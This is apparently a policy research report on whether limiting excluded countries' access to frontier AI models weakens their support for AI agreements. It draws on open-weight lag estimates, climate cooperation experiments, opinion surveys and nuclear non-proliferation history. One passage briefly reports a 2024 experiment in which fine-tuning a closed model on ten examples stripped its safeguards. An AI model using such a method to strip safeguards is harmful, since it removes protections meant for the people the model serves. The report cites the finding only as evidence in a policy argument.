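All of this depends on continued open releases. If they stopped everywhere, a year-long gate would delay every user by a full year. If the gates were also permanent, excluded institutions could keep the open models they already had but would fall further behind with each new closed model. The best open model is about three months behind the frontier, so a year after open releases stopped it would be 15 months behind, with a time horizon about 18 times shorter than the frontier's. Licensing under China's proposed export controls would probably have a much smaller effect, since each month a licence took would add only a month to the open-weight lag.

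### Checking the open-weight lag

When closed and open models take equally long to set up, the maximum added delay equals the open-weight lag, so published estimates of the lag offer a partial check on the firm's five months. Raschka finds that several major open models were two to six months behind at release: Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Ergo 175. Kimi K3 was about 133 days behind on Epoch AI's scores, so the estimate depends on the index used.

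Epoch AI's average of four months comes from a lenient test, which counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the scores. The average rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score. The average gap between the best open and closed models was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Five months is therefore a moderate estimate, and perhaps a little low.

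Tests may also overstate how well open models perform. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as making graphics and writing short research reports. None could reliably meet Epoch's standards, and the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart. If the lag for real office work is ten months, a six-month gate would add six months to the firm's delay instead of five, and a year-long gate would add ten.

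### Which institutions lose most

A six-month gate increases the bank's delay from one month to seven and the ministry's from 24 months to 27. The bank's delay becomes seven times as long, while the ministry's grows by an eighth. Connecting the ministry six months sooner would help it as much as lifting the gate.

The ministry's result depends on the assumed set-up times. If the ministry also needed two years to set up a small open model, perhaps because it had no engineers to adapt the model to the local language, the six-month gate would add six months, the same as for the bank. That would still lengthen the ministry's existing two-year wait by only a quarter.

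The calculation also assumes that nobody prepares while waiting. But a ministry can install cables and train staff before it has the model, and a firm can write its rules for using AI. If all preparation happened during the wait, each total would be the longer of the wait and the preparation time instead of their sum. A six-month gate would then add five months for the bank and nothing for the other two. The actual delay is probably between these two estimates, because staff can't test a model on their own systems until they have it, and few managers will pay for preparations without knowing when the gate will lift.

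Even the bank's maximum of nine months is short compared with the four decades that past technologies took on average to reach a country. That comparison is most relevant to institutions that have never used AI. A firm that already uses a developer's models can switch to the next one in a day, so it has almost no set-up work to do while it waits for a gate to end. If moving to an open model took the firm a month, a six-month gate would add the full six months. As more institutions in poorer countries start to use AI, more of them will be able to switch this quickly, and gates of the same length will delay them more.

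## Theory and experiments on unfair terms and cooperation

A six-month gate delays access for most excluded users by six months or less. Whether that delay turns a government against an AI agreement depends on what else the agreement offers and how fair its terms seem. Most experiments on such choices are about climate change.

### Reasons to refuse and reasons to sign

People often cooperate with those who cooperate with them and withhold help from those who don't, even when doing so leaves them worse off. A government that asked for access to Mythos and got no answer may see little reason to help Washington track smuggled chips.

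Governments also care about who wrote the rules. In *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma*, an essay in Modern Diplomacy, the Indonesian consultant Tuhu Nugraha complains that developing countries have less time to prepare for dangerous models and little say in what counts as harm. Nugraha wants these countries to share warnings and bargain as a group, but still calls common baselines essential. One essay can't represent a government's view, but it shows that resenting restricted access can lead someone to want more rules.

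A country excluded from a technology also has less to lose by refusing a supplier's demands. A supplier can threaten to cut off a customer, but that threat has little effect on a country that never had access. Refusing is even easier for a country that has already found a substitute, as India did with its own supercomputers.

Excluded governments also have good reasons to sign. Criminals with a powerful model can attack a bank in any country. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* points out that poor people have an incentive to help prevent a catastrophe because they risk as much as anyone else. Most excluded governments still depend on American cloud services and ordinary chatbots, which Washington could also take away. Some may hope to earn access by complying, as non-nuclear states hoped to get help with nuclear power.

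### How a rival's offer can change the decision

These reasons can be combined in one inequality. A government gains from joining an agreement if:

(M − N) + S > C + R

M is the value of the AI a country can use as a member, and N is the value of the AI it can use if it stays out, including anything a rival supplier offers. S is the extra safety it gets from joining. C is the cost of complying, and R is the political harm from accepting terms that its officials or voters consider unfair.

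Access affects a country's decision to sign an agreement mainly through the difference between the access it would have as a member and as a non-member. If everyone can use a model, or if members and non-members are both shut out, access gives no reason to sign. Giving access only to members does create a reason, so it can raise support for an agreement even if it also causes resentment.

Suppose an agreement would require a country to admit inspectors to its data centres and control re-exports of chips. Complying would cost $15 million a year, the government puts the political cost at $5 million, and the extra safety is worth $10 million. Open-weight models are worth $20 million a year to the country, and access to a frontier model would be worth $40 million. These figures are invented, and the table gives them in millions of dollars.

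| Situation | M − N | S | C + R | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members get the frontier model | 40 − 20 = 20 | 10 | 20 | Join |
| Same, but a rival offers AI worth 35 | 40 − 35 = 5 | 10 | 20 | Refuse |
| Members stay behind the gate | 20 − 20 = 0 | 10 | 20 | Refuse |
| Members stay behind the gate, but the agreement only covers testing rules | 20 − 20 = 0 | 10 | 7 | Join |

The rival's offer changes the country's decision even though the rival's AI is worse than the frontier model. The rival doesn't have to demand that the country stay out of the agreement, because the offer makes frontier access less valuable with or without that condition. The agreement's sponsors could win the country back by paying a little over a third of its compliance costs.

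In the third row, the country would refuse even without resentment (R = 0), because the extra safety alone doesn't cover the cost of inspections. Resentment matters more when an agreement is cheap and the country expects little from joining. In the last row, complying costs only $2 million. If the extra safety were worth $5 million instead of $10 million, the country would reject the testing rules only because of its resentment. Small countries may often be in this position, since they benefit from safer models whether or not they vote for the rules.

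### Where demand goes when access is cut off

If Gomes is right that limits on open-weight models drive people to unapproved tools and other suppliers, such limits lower N by less than they seem to. Governments could keep many of these users visible to auditors by offering subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. Gomes would rather let people download models freely and have checks built into the chips that run them, but accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from models with extreme capabilities.

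Gomes relies partly on a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the consultancy Gartner, which found that 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that their employees used banned public AI tools. That figure doesn't separate suspicion from evidence. It also doesn't compare employers that provided an approved chatbot with those that didn't, and Gomes's argument depends on that comparison.

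The case of the smuggled Nvidia chips has a similar problem, because it shows that some buyers turned to smugglers but not how many would have accepted a supervised alternative. The network also had links to China, which has far more money and engineering talent than most of the countries outside the 2026 gates. DeepSeek is Chinese too, and few other countries could have built its R1 model, which Gomes presents as proof that export controls can't stop a determined country from building strong AI.

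Gomes also points to the more than two million public models on the sharing site Hugging Face in 2025, and to free programs that run smaller models on home computers. People were already free to publish and download most of these models, so the growth can't be a reaction to a ban on them, but it suggests a ban would be hard to enforce.

The technical evidence is stronger. In a 2024 experiment that Gomes cites, researchers used OpenAI's service to train a closed model further on only ten examples. This removed the model's safeguards and cost less than $0.20. Restricting open-weight models would therefore leave part of the danger in place.

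The paper is about limits on open-weight models, whereas the gates of 2026 restricted access to a few proprietary ones. Excluded users could still legally download an open model, so they had less need of unofficial channels than Gomes assumes. It is more plausible that they would switch to other suppliers. DeepSeek's popularity in Africa fits this, but it is free and was popular before the gates. A better test would be whether foreign customers switched to Chinese models during the 19 days in June when Fable 5 was unavailable, and whether they came back.

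### Unequal players and a shared disaster

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, studied how unequal groups cope with a common danger. They divided 240 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, there was a 50% chance that everyone would lose everything.

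A computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In equal groups it took €2 a round from everyone. In unequal groups it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the "poor" players started making their own decisions with €28 and the "rich" with €40. In half of the groups, players could also make non-binding pledges of how much they would give.

| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
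|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

These differences are uncertain because there were only ten groups of each kind. Without pledges, the equal groups would outperform the unequal groups by this much about one time in six even if inequality had no effect. Pledges probably helped the unequal groups, but that result is also not statistically significant by the usual standard.

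The payoffs help explain why inequality might hurt cooperation. If everyone gave €2 in each of the seven remaining rounds, a rich player would finish with €26 and a poor player with €14. If nobody gave anything, a rich player would average €20 and a poor player €14. Equal contributions therefore gave poor players no financial reason to cooperate. If each rich player gave €20 and each poor player €8, everyone would finish with €20. Successful groups came close to this split.

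In failing groups, rich players gave about €13 each, compared with €20 in successful ones, and this difference accounts for four-fifths of the missing money. Poor players in failing groups gave about €6 each by choice, not far below the €8 they gave in successful ones, but they would not make up for what the rich held back. Early generosity also seems to have helped. In the first round in which they could choose how much to give, rich players gave an average of €3.17 in groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in groups that failed.

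An AI developer could make a similar early commitment by publishing the date a gate will open, or the conditions for opening it sooner. But the experiment doesn't test the effect of an outside option, because poor players couldn't leave for a rival group with a better offer. Each poor player also controlled a sixth of the possible contributions, whereas most countries outside the gates have neither large data centres nor much of the chip trade.

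### Which agreements voters accept

Governments also have to persuade their voters. In *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, Bechtel and Scheve (2012) ran a conjoint experiment in which 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States chose between pairs of imaginary climate agreements. A computer picked the features of each agreement at random, so they could estimate the effect of a feature from how often people chose agreements that included it.

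| Change in the agreement | Effect on support (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Household costs rise from 0.5% to 1% of GDP | −10 |
| 80 countries take part instead of 20 | +9 |
| 160 countries take part instead of 20 | +15 |
| Countries pay according to current emissions, instead of only rich countries paying | +5 to +7 |
| High penalties for missing targets instead of none | −5 |

Jordan (2013), in *A new approach to making climate treaties work*, a Stanford University summary of the published study, reports an increase of about 15 points from going from 20 countries to 80. The working paper reports that increase for going from 20 to 160. Jordan also reports that better design could turn majority opposition into majority support in three of the four countries. In the United States, better design raised support from 29% to 47%.

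These results suggest that exclusion could indirectly harm an agreement. If resentment reduced the number of participating countries from 160 to 80, support in rich countries would fall by about 6 points, roughly as much as if household costs rose by 0.3% of GDP. An agreement might then lose voters' support in the countries that build AI, even if it could work technically without the countries that left. However, evaluation standards would cost households much less than cutting emissions, so people may care less about who else takes part.

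Researchers disagree about how much reciprocity matters to voters. Before the main experiment, Bechtel and Scheve had people play a game in which they could give part of a possible prize to a stranger. Those who matched the stranger's generosity were almost twice as sensitive to the number of countries in an agreement. But Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, found little public enthusiasm for reciprocity in the United States and 25 other countries. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* later found that people support costly climate policies more when other countries also act. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what the studies asked, since someone can prefer a treaty that many countries have joined without wanting their own country to pollute more whenever another one does.

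Voters in rich countries seem to care less about fairness to poorer countries than about whether costs and decisions are shared. Gampfer, Bernauer and Kachi (2014) also used conjoint experiments in *Determinants of Public Support for International Climate Finance in Donor Countries*. People were more willing to fund climate projects in poorer countries if donors and recipients decided together how to spend the money, if the recipient government was efficient, and if other donors paid a large share. The recipients' income and the damage climate change was doing to them had no significant effect. By analogy, a plan to share frontier models might be easier to defend in the United States as a joint security programme than as compensation for countries that were left out.

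Vaccines are a closer parallel to AI models, because supplying one country first can make another wait. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* finds that American politicians who want to win elections have strong incentives to secure vaccines for their own population first. If voters think about AI in the same way, a government that shares a scarce model early may lose support at home. However, unless computing power is short, an AI company can serve a new customer without taking the model away from an American hospital.

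All of these studies examine what people in rich countries will accept or give. Bechtel and Scheve call for similar research in developing countries, where people might react differently to the same terms.

### What people outside the gates think of AI rules

The best experiment on AI rules includes developing countries. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person chose between two proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and did this nine times. The proposals aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

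People chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, but on average they chose international rules only about 3 points more often than national ones. People in Brazil, India, South Africa, Germany and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, while people in China preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was therefore strongest outside the two countries that lead in AI, which fits the idea that countries without frontier developers want these rules partly to restrain those that have them.

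Americans may be more open to international rules than this suggests. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, found that Americans preferred multinational bodies and public-private partnerships, even though they considered US dominance in AI very important. The two surveys offered different choices, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

Lundgren and Tallberg ran their survey in December 2025, four months before Anthropic launched Mythos Preview. The proposals in it didn't mention who could use the best models, who would run an international regulator or what the rules would cost. A Brazilian who likes international regulation in general might oppose a version that the US government controls. The respondents also came from online survey panels, so the Indian and South African samples probably leave out many people with the least access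 to AI.

The Pew Research Center reached more of these people by interviewing in person in most of the developing countries it surveyed. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how many adults in 25 countries trust various governments to regulate AI effectively. The table shows some of the results from early 2025.

| Country surveyed | Trust own country | Trust the EU | Trust the United States | Trust China |
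|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| South Africa | 64% | 42% | 50% | 57% |
| Kenya | 54% | 58% | 62% | 61% |
| Mexico | 50% | 35% | 24% | 38% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| Brazil | 36% | 26% | 35% | 32% |

A Chinese offer of AI would probably be easier to accept in Nigeria or Indonesia than in India, where people trust the United States far more than China. In Mexico, most people already distrusted American regulation of AI a year before access to frontier models was restricted, so distrust there now isn't evidence of a reaction to the restrictions.

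These answers may reflect people's views of governments more than their views of AI. Fewer than half of adults in India and Kenya had heard anything about AI, yet nearly nine in ten Indians trusted their country to regulate it. Poushter and colleagues also found that people who like a foreign power in general are more likely to trust it on AI. A restriction on model access that few people have heard of is unlikely to change such answers quickly.

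More recent surveys also suggest that attitudes change slowly. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, finds that attitudes have changed little since a sudden shift between 2022 and 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Excitement and nervousness about AI are nearly equal worldwide, and the same people often feel both. People in Asia and Latin America tend to be more excited, while those in Europe and North America tend to be more nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which combines several surveys, finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it.

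Enthusiasm for AI could raise or lower support for an agreement. People who expect a lot from AI may be angrier about losing access to it. They may also see less need for safety rules, since Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety was weaker among people who considered AI less risky. But Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance*, found that people who think AI benefits society have more trust in a wide range of bodies that might govern it, including those of rival countries. If people become convinced of AI's benefits by using it, a long restriction on access could slowly erode that trust. However, the survey shows only that the two attitudes are correlated, and trust in institutions may instead lead people to expect better things from technology.

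### From voters to governments

A foreign ministry knows more about AI agreements than most voters, and it can trade a vote on AI for help with debt or defence. Lundgren and Tallberg offer a limited check on whether these differences change the results. They looked separately at respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs. These respondents are probably more like government officials than the average voter is, but they don't have to answer to a president or a security service. They cared less about safety relative to innovation, but were no more or less favourable to international rules.

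No experiment described here varies whether people in a developing country can use an AI model and then measures their support for an agreement. A conjoint experiment could do this by varying when each proposal would give members frontier models and what a rival would offer countries that stayed out. It would directly measure how these terms affect support, though still among voters.

Repeating Lundgren and Tallberg's survey would be simpler. It covers India, which was on the June list of countries with access to Mythos, and Brazil and South Africa, which were not. If support for international rules had fallen in Brazil and South Africa but held steady in India, that would be some evidence that exclusion reduces support, although three countries are too few to rule out other causes.

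## What happened when weapons-related technology was withheld

Governments have argued over access to nuclear technology for more than fifty years, so there is a long record of how countries respond when others withhold a dangerous technology. Nearly all countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite its unequal terms. Some later refused stricter inspections, but usually for several reasons.

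### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, has different rules for different members. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, could keep their arsenals for the time being. Every other member had to promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and had to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that civilian nuclear material is not going into bombs.

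Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons got two promises in return for agreeing not to acquire them. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge as fully as possible. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Neither promise has a deadline, and Article IV doesn't oblige anyone to sell a particular reactor to a particular country.

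Nuclear technology has peaceful uses well beyond electricity. More than 700 Brazilian hospitals and clinics use nuclear techniques, according to Brazil's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a report to other NPT members. Brazil also sends about 50 technicians abroad for training each year through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme.

India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries began meeting the next year to agree on common conditions for nuclear sales, and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They were especially cautious about selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, because both can make material for bombs. In 1992 they agreed to stop supplying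 most countries that did not let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect all their nuclear activities.

Many developing countries objected that a group of exporters had narrowed their Article IV rights without consulting them. A country could join the treaty, pass every inspection and still find nobody willing to sell it an enrichment plant. Excluded governments have a similar complaint about restricted AI models, since the countries and companies that have the technology decide who else may use it.

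### Countries that resented the treaty and joined it

The supplier controls did not stop the treaty from growing. It had fewer than 100 members in 1975 and almost 180 in 1995, though some of these were newly independent countries. It now has 191 (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025, *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*). The notable exceptions are Israel, India and Pakistan (L'Orient Today). North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but no country has left in protest at supplier controls.

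Members could have weakened the treaty in 1995, when they had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a limited time. The previous conference, in 1990, had failed to agree on a final declaration because of disputes over disarmament, a ban on nuclear tests and guarantees against nuclear attack, according to MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*. Members still extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote.

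Countries without nuclear weapons had good reasons to agree in 1995 to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. A country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours have none either, and it would lose that protection if the treaty lapsed. The countries with weapons also made concessions, including a commitment to finish negotiating a test ban by 1996 and support for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. But the other members gave up much of their leverage, because they could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire if these promises were not kept. Most countries signed a test ban in 1996, but it has never taken effect, and the Middle Eastern zone has not been established.

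Brazil refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for three decades because it considered the treaty discriminatory. When it joined in 1998, it gave the end of the Cold War and the treaty's stronger review process as its reasons. In its 2015 report, Brazil still complained that nuclear weapons underpin an "unjust and discriminatory international order", but by then it belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had written the group's guidelines into its own law. A government can therefore object to how powerful countries control a technology and still help enforce the controls.

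### Who refused stricter inspections

Resentment may have reduced cooperation more when the IAEA asked for wider powers. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme alongside the activities it declared. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, including some where a country has declared no nuclear material. A country can refuse the protocol without breaking the NPT.

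At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 countries without nuclear weapons had both ordinary safeguards and the Additional Protocol in force, 47 had only ordinary safeguards, and four had neither, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt are among the 47. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows that Algeria signed the protocol in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024.

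Brazil offers unusually direct evidence that a sense of unfairness can affect policy, because it openly links its refusal of further nuclear inspection commitments to the unequal bargain. Its 2008 national defence strategy rules out such commitments until the countries with nuclear weapons make progress on disarming. In 2015, Brazil added that any new checks on countries that had already given up nuclear weapons must be weighed against how well the nuclear-armed countries were meeting their own treaty obligations.

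But Brazil also had commercial and military secrets to protect. It had developed its own uranium enrichment technology after foreign suppliers refused to share theirs, and it is building a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2004 it argued with the IAEA over how much of its centrifuges inspectors could see. That year its ambassador in Washington, Roberto Abdenur, called the protocol good but said it "should not be standard", Arms Control Today reported. He wanted Brazil to be recognised as a special case because it had ended a weapons programme. The IAEA and a joint Brazilian-Argentine agency still carried out about 60 on-site inspections a year at Brazil's 25 nuclear facilities.

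Brazil may have refused the protocol partly because other countries had earlier refused to supply it. If it had bought enrichment services abroad on terms it trusted, it would have had less secret technology to hide from inspectors. However, Brazil's military wanted an independent nuclear industry in any case, so Brazil might have developed the technology even with easier access. Similarly, India built its own supercomputer after being refused one, and the supplier had no say over the machine India built.

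Egypt's refusal has more to do with Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons and has never joined the treaty. Egypt objects to accepting more inspections while Israel's main nuclear sites remain closed to inspectors. A better offer of reactors would probably not settle that dispute.

South Africa shares many of Brazil's complaints about disarmament but made the opposite decision. It concluded an Additional Protocol in 2002 and wants every country to adopt one, according to Hiroshima for Peace. South Africa had built and then dismantled a small nuclear arsenal, so it may have had a reason to prove that no weapons were left.

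The large number of countries that accepted the protocol is limited evidence of goodwill, because extra inspections are a small burden for countries with little to inspect. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Membership, Safeguards Agreements, and Additional Protocols* (2021) lists Afghanistan, Angola and Antigua and Barbuda as having it in force, along with simplified safeguards for countries with very little nuclear material. The countries that refused matter more because they include some with reactors, trained engineers and, in Brazil's case, an enrichment plant. An AI agreement could likewise include most of the developing world but leave out the few countries with large data centres.

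### India's exemption of 2008

In September 2008, under pressure from the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that customers must open all their nuclear activities to inspection. India could now import reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons and military facilities, although it had tested bombs in 1974 and 1998 and had never signed the NPT. NPT members that had given up nuclear weapons for access to civilian technology saw India get that access without doing the same.

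The exemption caused a great deal of anger but little measurable loss of support for the NPT. No member left. The 2010 review conference agreed on a final document, and Angola, Albania, Andorra and Antigua and Barbuda all brought Additional Protocols into force between 2010 and 2013. The clearest setback came from Pakistan, which is outside the treaty. Since 2009 it has blocked talks on banning the production of nuclear material for weapons, and it complains about India's special treatment. It also fears that a ban would preserve India's lead in such material, so it might have blocked the talks even without the exemption.

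The suppliers broke their own rule in 2008. An AI developer could do similar damage by publishing security criteria for access and then waiving them for a favoured ally. Countries that had met the criteria would have reason to feel cheated, even if their access was no worse than before.

### Why review conferences fail

NPT members hold a conference about every five years to review the treaty. They need consensus to adopt a final document, so any member can block one. Only four of the eleven conferences have produced an agreed review of how members were carrying out the treaty.

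| Conference | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | No final declaration | Disputes over disarmament, nuclear tests and guarantees against attack |
| 1995 | Indefinite extension, but no agreed review | Concessions secured the extension; disputes over disarmament remained |
| 2015 | No final document | The United States opposed a plan for a conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction |
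| 2022 | No final document | Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | No final document | The United States and Iran could not agree on a paragraph about Iran |

The most recent NPT review conference ended on 22 May 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on language declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, never put the text forward because he knew there was no consensus. He then tried to get agreement on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

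Analysts disagree about what these failures mean. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) points out that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* (2026) argues that the problem is deeper, because countries with nuclear weapons now treat disarmament as separate from the obligations they enforce on others. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, and every nuclear-armed country is modernising its arsenal.

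Goodman's explanation fits the immediate causes better. Nuclear powers led the opposition to the final documents of 2015 and 2022, and the dispute in 2026 was about war and suspected cheating. Access played little part in any of these disputes. But the 2026 conference supports part of BASIC's case. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, Ireland, New Zealand and South Africa complained afterwards that those powers had shown too little flexibility. The six had been willing to compromise and did not threaten to leave.

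A failed conference leaves the treaty and its inspections in force, so it is a poor measure of how much cooperation has been lost. The greater danger is that countries gradually stop believing that others will keep their promises. If enough of them do, more may refuse the next request for stricter checks, as Brazil did.

### Whether sharing nuclear technology spreads the bomb

Although withholding a technology can cause resentment, sharing it may spread the danger that an agreement is meant to prevent. Fuhrmann (2009) tested this in *Spreading Temptation* with data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, increased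 the risk.

Civilian nuclear aid trains people, supplies equipment and makes a bomb look achievable to leaders who might otherwise not consider one. India's first test is one example. The Rising Powers Initiative lists further cases from a later book by Fuhrmann, including American aid to Iran before its revolution, Soviet aid to Libya, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq. Suppliers mostly gave this aid to strengthen alliances, counter rivals or secure oil.

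A correlation like Fuhrmann's could also arise if governments that already wanted a bomb asked for civilian nuclear help first. Military threats make this more likely because they give a government a reason to seek both. In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), four other researchers responded to Fuhrmann's article. One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had found in his own research that the danger came mainly from a narrower kind of help, such as bomb designs or plants that make weapons material.

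Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the IAEA's own technical cooperation programme, which is the most widely available source of nuclear assistance and part of what countries get for joining the system. They found that countries receiving projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes mining, enrichment and the handling of spent fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The finding does not show that the programme's many projects in medicine, farming and water have the same effect. It does suggest that an agency that rewards membership with access to technology can, in some cases, help a member towards building the weapons it has promised not to build.

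In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller reached the more reassuring conclusion that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely than others to seek or obtain nuclear weapons. Of the more than fifteen countries that have sought a bomb since the first power reactor opened in the 1950s, only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan had an energy programme before seeking one, and only Argentina already had a working power reactor.

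Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build. But it also makes secrecy harder, because a country with reactors deals with foreign companies and admits inspectors. It gives suppliers leverage too. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium from a few exporters, so a country caught seeking a bomb could lose its electricity supply and its reputation. According to Miller, this threat helps explain why Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan have no nuclear weapons.

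These findings conflict less than they seem to. Fuhrmann counted many kinds of agreements, including those on training and research reactors, while Miller looked at programmes to generate electricity. A country can learn a lot from a research reactor without coming to depend on imported fuel, so this kind of help may carry much of the risk of weapons development while giving the supplier little leverage. All the studies also rely on the small number of countries that tried to build a bomb. With so few cases, a real effect can easily fail to reach statistical significance, and a few unusual countries can make an effect appear where there is none.

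Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller and uses the history of Yugoslavia to argue that civil nuclear cooperation can seriously slow a developing country's progress towards a bomb. Foreign contacts can give scientists other careers and loyalties, which makes them harder for a dictator to direct. One country can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason not to assume that technical help always adds to a government's military capacity.

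### Sanctions and the value of having something to lose

Nicholas Miller of Brown University also studied what happens when a supplier threatens to withdraw help. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that since the late 1970s American sanctions have deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting weapons programmes, but have failed to stop programmes that were already running. Miller notes that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

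Studies that look only at countries under sanctions miss this success. A government that expects sanctions to hurt usually gives up its plans before sanctions begin. The governments that go ahead are those that want a bomb most or have the least to lose, so sanctions appear to fail. Other changes may also have reduced the number of new programmes, including the growth of the NPT, tighter supplier controls and the end of the Cold War.

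Miller's findings support giving AI access to countries that sign an agreement, as long as they keep it. But the condition has to be limited to the agreement itself. Miller (2019) recommends that governments lift sanctions promptly once a country complies, and put nuclear restraint ahead of other disputes with it. By the same logic, the United States would weaken an AI agreement if it withdrew a compliant country's access to models over tariffs, as Leicht fears it might.

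A promise of access is also only useful if later governments keep it. An H-Diplo/ISSF review of Miller's book cites President Trump's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal as a sign of how tempting it is for one political party to abandon the other's commitments. A small country deciding whether to admit inspectors to its data centres would have to consider how long it would keep the model it gets in return.

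Rival suppliers also weaken the threat of a cut-off. Miller noted in 2017 that American companies were building only a handful of the more than fifty power reactors under construction worldwide, and that Russia had come to dominate the export market. The United States sometimes asked buyers to give up enrichment and plutonium extraction entirely. Miller advised against this because buyers could turn to Russia, which did not ask for it. Strict conditions on American AI models could likewise send buyers to Chinese ones. Nuclear exporters limited this problem by agreeing on common conditions through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes Russia and China, but American and Chinese AI developers have no such group.

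### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons for everyone. It has no permanent class of privileged members, and all the countries that declared stockpiles have now destroyed them. Members still disagreed over access to chemicals and equipment. In 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, a number of mostly Western countries had formed the Australia Group to coordinate export controls on these goods, and they kept the controls after the convention took effect. Iran and other developing countries objected that members in good standing should be able to trade freely for peaceful purposes, as Article XI of the convention seems to promise.

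Few countries stayed out over this complaint. The convention has 193 members, including Iran, and India joined the Australia Group in 2018 after years of criticising such arrangements. Countries probably joined the convention partly because it restricts sales of the most dangerous chemicals to non-members, so a country with a chemical industry loses trade by staying outside. Egypt has not joined, again citing Israel, which signed the convention but never ratified it.

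Article X of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention makes a similar promise of peaceful exchange, but the convention has no inspectors. Members spent several years negotiating a verification system. Some developing countries wanted it to loosen the Australia Group's export controls, while Western governments wanted to keep them. The United States ended the talks in 2001 by rejecting the draft, arguing that the system would not catch cheats and would endanger business secrets and biological defence work. The access dispute made agreement harder, but winning the support of excluded countries would not have been enough to save the system, because the decisive refusal came from a country with one of the world's most advanced biotechnology industries.

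### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

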